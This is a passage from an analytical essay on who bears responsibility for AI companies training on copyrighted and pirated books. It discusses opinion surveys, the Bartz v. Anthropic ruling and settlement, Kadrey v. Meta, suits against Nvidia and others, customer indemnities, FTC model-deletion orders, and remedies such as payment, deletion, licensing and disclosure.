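### Whether people mind how developers got the data

Most people object to training AI on copyrighted work without consent when asked about it directly. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* surveyed 212 members of the public, of whom 90% opposed such training and 4% supported it. Among the 76 academics and professionals surveyed who work on AI, 64% opposed it and 31% supported it. Respondents came from university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, and most lived in Europe, so these figures don't represent any country's population. The gap between the two groups is still large,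 and practitioners have more to gain from free data.

More than half of the public respondents also used chatbots, so if 90% opposed the training, at least 40% both opposed it and used chatbots. Some of them may not have known what their chatbot was trained on, while others may have thought that their own use made no difference. The survey included no questions about this, so its results don't show whether people who objected saw themselves as complicit.

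People can strongly oppose unauthorised training without regarding it as theft. Economist Writing Every Day's *Summary of You Wouldn't Steal a Car* (2026) describes an experiment in which players in a virtual world could take things from each other while researchers studied their chat. Players called it stealing when someone took an object and left the owner without it, but not when someone made a copy and the owner kept the original. This suggests that people wouldn't ordinarily call what developers did "theft", but Goetze could reply that his argument concerns consent and doesn't depend on the word.

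Darcy, Karabegovic and Mercier (2025) offer another explanation of why people dislike copying. In their experiments on plagiarism, moral judgments changed when the wrong person got the credit, even if the change was subtle. That would explain why people object when someone passes off a picture in Greg Rutkowski's style as their own. It explains less well why they would object to a model that learned grammar from 100,000 novels without crediting anyone.

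Artists' opinions matter differently from the public's, because whether training wrongs an artist depends partly on whether that artist would have agreed to it, while public opinion is at most evidence. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) reports that 81% of about 250 artists wanted developers to disclose in detail what they train on. The artists agreed much less about payment. About 20% would have donated their work freely, while 22% wanted no money but objected to anyone using it for profit. Only 9% chose a flat fee, the usual form of a licence. Almost all the creative workers in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) wanted developers to ask before training on their work, except for employees who said their company owned what they made.

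A lab therefore can't assume that a standard fee would have satisfied every artist. It also can't excuse itself by citing the artists who would have given their work away, because it could have identified them only by asking.

### Whether objections change what people use or buy

There is less evidence about whether people act on these objections. Participants in *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025) linked their willingness to use AI features to whether developers had permission to use the training data and had paid for it. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) reports interviews with queer artists who refuse generative AI. One artist said that asking for consent would make it "a lot more ethical", but she still worried that people would use the models to make pictures that demeaned others. These answers suggest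 that consent matters to some potential users, but they don't show whether those users would pay more for a licensed tool.

Wang, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI and Artists*, came closer to measuring what people would pay. They showed 168 people pairs of AI-generated pictures that differed in price, from $14.99 to $49.99, and in what the artist received, and asked which, if either, they would be most likely to buy. Participants would pay more if the artist got a percentage of each sale, or if the AI had used no particular artist's style. A flat fee for letting the AI learn the style had no clear effect, although it was the option most like a training licence.

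This may mean that buyers care about the artist whose style appears in the picture they buy, and much less about the others whose work went into the model. But a sample of 168 people is too small to rule out a modest effect of the flat fee, and the purchases were hypothetical. In the same study, 87% agreed that artists deserve fair compensation when an AI uses their style, though agreeing didn't require them to pay anything.

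Other experiments vary only whether people are told that AI made a work. *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) gave 654 people a short story labelled as written by a human or by AI and asked what they would pay to finish reading it. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) describes a similar experiment with electronic dance music, where telling listeners that AI had made a song did not lower their ratings. Neither experiment varied where the training data came from. People may mark down an AI story because they think it insincere, or enjoy an AI song without wondering whose music the model learned from.

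### Whom people hold responsible

For *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2024) held an online exhibition in which 432 people made AI pictures, judged them or did both. Participants were most likely to name the user and the artists whose work was in the training data as authors, and to give them rights over the picture. They were less likely to choose the company or the model. These findings are close to Khosrowi's idea that users and artists create the picture together, but they concern credit. Because people treated Robin's credit and blame so differently, we can't infer that participants would also blame users more than companies.

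How people assign blame can depend on which parties they are allowed to choose. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where AI had contributed to some harm, such as a fake kidnapping or a loss of data. They divided the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system, and about a third of them gave some to the AI. The researchers then explained that the law can't hold an AI system at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user instead of the deployer in between 27% and 73% of these cases, depending on how the researchers counted.

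Of the scenarios in these experiments, the one that comes closest to testing blame for taking data is about a leaked manuscript and a company that trains its AI on users' uploads by default. But it treats the model's trainer and deployer as one party. In these experiments, participants never judge the builder, trainer, fine-tuner, deployer and user separately.

An experiment that did so could use the invented chain. Researchers would create 12 versions by randomly varying three things: whether the lab's books were licensed, scraped from open websites or pirated; whether the hospital and the nurse knew; and whether their use helped to pay for more copying. Participants would rate the blame each party deserves from 0 to 100, then say how much each should pay the authors. The ratings should be separate, because if they had to add up to 100, leaving one party out would shift its blame to the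 others. The story should also include a second hospital that saves the same amount with a licensed model, to supply the bystander missing from Lindauer and Barry's cases. If answers varied about as much as the credit ratings for Robin did, 100 people per version would be enough to detect a difference of about 5 points between licensed and pirated books.

The philosophical accounts predict different results. If blame follows causal contribution and a nurse knows about the piracy, people should blame her more when her use helps to pay for further copying. If they blame her just as much when it doesn't, they may be reacting to what her use seems to endorse. If people think benefiting by itself creates a duty, they should ask the first hospital to pay more than the second, even when the first knew nothing about the piracy.

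None of these results would show that the nurse is to blame, since most people can be wrong about a moral question, especially one they had never thought about before the survey. But Butt and Knight both use reactions to imaginary cases as evidence, so it matters whether other people share those reactions and whether the reactions change with details that should be irrelevant. If most people blamed the nurse, a philosopher who thinks she is innocent would need to argue for her innocence instead of saying that it is obvious.

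## What courts and regulators have ordered, and from whom

Courts rule only on claims brought against named defendants, so a judge can't assign blame across the whole chain at once. People tend to sue companies that have money and have plainly copied something, so a lack of lawsuits against hospitals, for example, wouldn't prove that hospitals are innocent. The legal record therefore shows how institutions divide responsibility in practice, but not how it ought to be divided.

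### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three American authors sued Anthropic in August 2024, and Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on part of their case, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, in June 2025. He found that one of the company's founders had downloaded Books3 in early 2021 and at least five million books from Library Genesis in June 2021, knowing that both were pirated. The company downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror in 2022. It could have bought books, but its chief executive wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". In 2024 it began buying millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, and contractors cut them up and scanned them.

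American copyright law permits some copying without permission as *fair use*. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the market for the original. Alsup applied this test separately to three sets of copies:

- *Copies made for training* were fair use. He compared the model to a reader who learns from books and then writes something different.
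- *Scans of books the company had bought* were also fair use, because each scan replaced a paper copy.
- *The pirated library* was not. Anthropic kept the books even after deciding not to train on them, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, a summary of the ruling, notes that paying for authorised copies later did not change this.

On this analysis, the wrong is taking and keeping the files, and a customer who uses the finished model has no part in it. But the authors did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their books, and Alsup said such a claim would make this a different case.

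### Who was paid, and what happened to the models

The parties settled before any trial over the pirated library. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who sits on the same California court as Alsup, approved the terms in July 2026, in *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Anthropic must pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,000 per work. The authors and publishers who own the rights share the money. By April, they had filed claims for 91.3% of the works.

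The lawyers asked for $187.5 million and got about $101.56 million, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). That leaves roughly $2,900 per work before other costs. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments, of about 70% of each award, were expected in the week of 23 November 2026.

Many authors whose books Anthropic took will get nothing from the settlement, which covers only books that had a standard catalogue number and whose owners had registered them with the US Copyright Office in time. Anthropic had downloaded over seven million copies, and the number of books covered is about 7% of that total. The share of distinct books covered is higher because some copies were duplicates. A foreign novelist whose publisher never registered her book is excluded, even though her book was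 taken in the same way as a registered American one. She keeps any right she has to sue, but she would have to bring her own case.

These limits also affect whether piracy is profitable. The lab in the invented chain saved 50 million dollars in fees on its 100,000 books. If it later had to pay 3,000 dollars per book, it would owe 300 million. If only 7% of the books qualified, it would owe 21 million and still be 29 million ahead.

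Anthropic must also destroy the files it downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi, and any copies made from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. It keeps its models, though one author asked the court to have them deleted. Others wanted licensing schemes or credit in Claude's answers, but Martínez-Olguín held that all these requests went beyond the settlement. She quoted the company's statement that neither library was in the training data of any model it had released commercially.

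That statement seems at first to conflict with Alsup's finding that Anthropic trained various models on parts of its pirated collections. Anthropic has since offered an explanation in a suit by Daniel Gilbert, an author who opted out of the settlement. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic says it halted a 2022 training run* (2026), the company says it used the books only for research models, stopped a training run in October 2022 to remove them, and started again at a cost of about 5 million dollars. The new model became Claude 1. No court has tested Anthropic's account, and the statement in the settlement doesn't mention Books3.

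A buyer could easily be misled about whether Claude was trained on the pirated books. ABC News said it was in the headline of *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). If Anthropic's account is right, a hospital that uses Claude is paying a company that pirated millions of books, but isn't using a model trained on those two libraries. That difference should matter to someone who thinks it disrespectful to use what was taken from people, but not to someone whose concern is funding future copying.

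Anthropic also says it still uses text from LibGen in a filter that stops Claude from reproducing existing works. The pirated copies therefore give authors some protection, though it is unclear how long this can continue if the company has to destroy them.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge of the same court, ruled for Meta in a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). Meta had considered buying licences, found it harder than expected, and downloaded books from pirate libraries instead. Because the purpose of the downloading was training, and the training was fair use, Chhabria held that the downloading was fair use too. The piracy was relevant to whether Meta had acted in bad faith, but the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* quotes him as saying that it didn't "move the needle".

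The judges also disagreed about harm to authors. Alsup gave no weight to the concern that models would flood the market with competing books. Chhabria thought this could matter a great deal, and Meta won largely because the thirteen authors had presented no real evidence of it.

This disagreement matters more to customers than the one about piracy does. The download is over before any customer uses the model, but if the wrong is flooding the market, some customers take part in it. Someone who uses Llama to publish forty romances a month would contribute directly to the harm, whereas the nurse's handover notes don't compete with any novel.

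Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the authors suing Meta are asking for permission to appeal. They are also pursuing a claim about BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file usually also upload pieces of it to others. Meta may therefore have distributed pirated books as well as downloading them. Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* reports Meta's argument that any uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use.

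Most of the record treats a company as a single party, but in October 2026 a magistrate judge ordered Meta to identify every person who decided to download or torrent the pirate libraries, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026). Meta's answer could help separate those who made the plan from those who carried it out, a distinction that Kutz and the Vatican both make.

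Meta has admitted training its first two Llama models on parts of Books3, but said in August 2026 that it did not believe it had torrented the collection. The rights holders say that a former researcher, Stephen Roller, has testified that he torrented Books3 while he worked at Meta, and that he later deleted his copy because of the litigation. Meta replies that Roller couldn't say when he downloaded it and conceded that he might have done so for himself or another employer. Van der Sar's *Ex-Meta Researcher Torrented Pirated Books Dataset* reports both accounts. No court has ruled on which is correct, and a related case is due for trial in spring 2027.

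### Following the books further down

Authors sued the chip maker Nvidia in March 2024 and filed a new version of their complaint on 24 November 2026, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Accused of Seeding Pirated Books via BitTorrent*. They allege that Nvidia shared books from pirate libraries with Adobe, in a project to extract text from 250 million pages of PDFs, and that Adobe agreed in return to use Nvidia's language models in some products. They also allege that Nvidia offered pirated books to the AI companies Cohere and Imbue. Slashdot's *Nvidia Seeded Pirated Books and Shared Them With Adobe, Authors Allege* (2026) notes that the authors have no direct knowledge that their own books were among those shared. Nvidia has argued that training on books is fair use.

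If the allegations are true, Adobe received the books themselves, not just a model trained on them. Adobe would then be a principal in any copying it did, and Nvidia would be an accomplice in that copying as well as a principal in its own. The authors accuse Nvidia of both distributing books and helping others infringe.

In a separate lawsuit filed in December 2025, the writer Elizabeth Lyon alleged that Adobe had trained a small language model on a dataset derived from an earlier one that included Books3. If she is right, Adobe got the books indirectly. That is little defence under American copyright law, because people who copy a work without permission are liable even if they didn't know it was protected. A court can reduce the damages to as little as $200 a work if the infringement was innocent, or raise them to as much as $150,000 if it was wilful.

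On 22 December 2025 John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, and five other writers sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Perplexity in the same California court, alleging that all six companies had used pirated copies of their books. The writers think the Anthropic settlement was too small. It came to 3,000 dollars per book, which is 2% of the statutory maximum, and Carreyrou hopes for an amount closer to that maximum.

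Perplexity, a search company, is the closest of the six to a fine-tuner, because it has built some of its models by training Llama further. But the writers accuse it of copying books itself, so their suit doesn't test whether fine-tuning someone else's model alone makes a company liable.

### Whether anyone has held a customer liable

No court or regulator seems to have held a fine-tuner, business customer or end user liable for how someone else obtained the training data. In the closest cases, the defendants answered for their own conduct.

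Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up, trained its search tool on memos that a contractor had written using summaries from Westlaw, a rival service. In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware held that Ross had infringed the copyright in more than 2,000 of those summaries. Ross appealed. The contractor had originally taken the material from Westlaw, but Ross trained the tool and made its own copies. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the police 2.5 million kronor after officers used Clearview AI. The fine was for the police's own unlawful handling of people's biometric data, not for Clearview's scraping.

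A hospital that downloads a model may be at more risk than one that uses it over the internet, if the weights count as a copy of the books the model was trained on. Within a week in November 2025, two courts reached different answers on whether weights contain copies of training data. The High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. A court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT could reproduce on request. It also held OpenAI, not the users who had typed simple prompts, responsible for those outputs.

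American law has also become less demanding of people who merely help others infringe. In March 2026 the Supreme Court held, in a case about the internet provider Cox, that a provider is not liable for its customers' copying just because it knowingly serves pirates. It must intend its service to be used for infringement, which it shows by encouraging infringement or by supplying a service tailored to it. This is closer to Kutz's view than to the amended version, on which knowing contribution is enough. A hospital that subscribes to an AI model for help with handover notes clearly would not be liable under this test.

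European privacy law comes closest to requiring customers to check where a model's data came from. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advised that an organisation deploying someone else's model should make an appropriate check on whether the developer had processed personal data unlawfully. What counts as appropriate depends on the risk, and the advice covers personal data, not works such as novels.

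### What indemnities do to the reason for asking

Many business customers have contracts that protect them against copyright claims. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend customers against such claims over their use of its Copilot assistants, and to pay if they lost. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made similar promises within a few months. Google's covers claims about both its training data and its models' output. These promises generally protect businesses rather than people with personal accounts, and they lapse if a customer tries to infringe or switches off the safety filters. Meta's licence for Llama instead requires anyone who uses the model to protect Meta against claims arising from that use.

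An indemnity weakens a customer's reason to ask where the data came from. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 1% chance of a claim about the training data that would cost it a million dollars. Its expected loss is 10,000 dollars, so it might sensibly pay a specialist 6,000 dollars for 60 hours of checking. If the supplier will cover any loss, the hospital has no financial reason to pay for that checking.

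This can still be a good arrangement. The lab knows where the books came from and can avoid the problem far more cheaply than its customers can, so it makes sense for the lab to pay. But this works only if the lab faces a real prospect of paying. Hardly anyone sues customers over training data, so the promise costs the lab little, and it removes the customer's one selfish reason to ask where the books came from.

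An indemnity also can't remove blame. If anything, it makes ignorance harder to plead, because a hospital that negotiates protection against claims about training data has considered that such claims might arise. Suppliers could help by making the indemnity conditional on the hospital checking where the data came from, but they have little reason to propose this, since they would have to answer the hospital's questions.

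### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further than the copyright courts by making companies destroy models. Its best-known order concerned Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The Commission alleged that Everalbum misled customers about how the app recognised faces, used their photos to develop face recognition technology that it sold to businesses, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The 2021 order imposed no fine but required Everalbum to delete the photos from closed accounts, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without consent, and any face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures.

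Later orders were similar. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms derived from data its diet app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the Commission required similar deletions by Edmodo, an education company, and by Ring, a doorbell camera maker that had used customers' private videos to train its software.

The December 2023 order against Rite Aid is more relevant to the lower end of the chain because Rite Aid was a deployer. The pharmacy company used face recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. The Commission ordered it to stop using such systems for five years, delete the pictures and anything developed from them, and tell third parties who had received them to delete them too. The Commission again acted on what the company had done to its own customers, rather than on how anyone had trained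 the original software. But the order shows that a regulator can send an instruction along a chain, which the creators of condemned datasets mostly failed to do.

Deletion doesn't help everyone it is meant to help. Deleting the description of a woman's face protects her, because a company could use it to pick her out of a crowd. Deleting a general face recognition model does much less for her, because the model can recognise strangers just as easily and her photo made almost no difference to it. Deleting the model mainly stops the company from profiting from it, which may deter others.

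Deletion also hurts some parties more than others. Everalbum's successor said it had already released a newer model trained without the app's photos, so it probably lost little. A small company with one model could go out of business. The hospital would lose software its nurses rely on, though it did nothing like what the lab did. And if the lab has published its weights, an order against the lab leaves thousands of copies on other people's computers. Deletion is worth these drawbacks when a model can produce images of abused children. But if a model was trained on novels, their authors would gain little from its deletion, and most would probably rather be paid.

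Machine unlearning adjusts a finished model instead of destroying it. Whether this is a good compromise depends on the purpose of the deletion. If a novelist wants the model to stop reciting her book, unlearning or a filter may be enough, provided that someone keeps testing it. If the aim is to remove every trace of the book, unlearning is unreliable, as Xu and Zhang's tests showed. If the aim is to take away the lab's gain, unlearning hardly helps, because the model would write almost as well as before. Unlearning would also not satisfy an order like Everalbum's, because the adjusted model would still be one that the company developed with the photos.

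Anthropic's account of 2022 suggests a better approach. Starting again cost it about 5 million dollars because it stopped before the model was finished and before anyone depended on it. A regulator could get some of the same benefit by banning a lab from using the data in its next model and giving it a year to retire the current one. The hospital would have time to prepare, and the lab could not keep profiting from the books indefinitely.

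### What each remedy does for the people wronged

| Remedy | What the people wronged get | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Money for past copying | Gives them no say over future use; may miss those who never registered |
| Deletion | An end to some uses | Pays nothing; misses copies held by others |
| Licensing | Money and a choice, if they are asked | Comes too late for copying already done |
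| Disclosure | A chance to learn that they were wronged | Repairs nothing by itself |

Licensing comes closest to what most authors say they want. Chhabria expected that a company whose fair use defence failed would usually pay for a licence, and would have to stop using the work only if it couldn't or wouldn't pay. In November 2024 HarperCollins offered some authors 2,500 dollars a book for a three-year training licence, with another 2,500 for the publisher. The Anthropic settlement pays less than that 5,000 dollar total for each pirated book, but it covers only past conduct and doesn't license the company to use the book again.

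Under Alsup's ruling, however, Anthropic can buy a used paperback, scan it and train on the scan without a licence. Authors earn no royalty on second-hand sales, so a novelist might get 3,000 dollars from a company that pirated her book and nothing from one that bought a used copy. Only the first company broke the law, but if training without her consent is what wrongs her, both companies wronged her, and the payment for piracy doesn't address that.

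Disclosure takes little effort and makes the other remedies possible, because people can't claim payment for a use they don't know about, but it also makes a developer easier to sue. According to PayAuthors' *Jamendo refiles its copyright suit against NVIDIA* (2026), the music company Jamendo alleges that Nvidia trained audio models on a collection of songs released only for non-commercial use, and bases this claim partly on Nvidia's own research papers.

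Investors are better informed than authors about how developers obtain training data. When Anthropic applied to sell shares in October 2026, it warned investors about its copyright risks in its prospectus (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*). Companies give such warnings because shareholders can sue over what a prospectus leaves out. Authors would learn more if leaving a pirate library out of a training summary cost a developer as much as leaving a risk out of a prospectus, or if a developer that named its sources and offered to pay owed less than one whose sources came out only in court.
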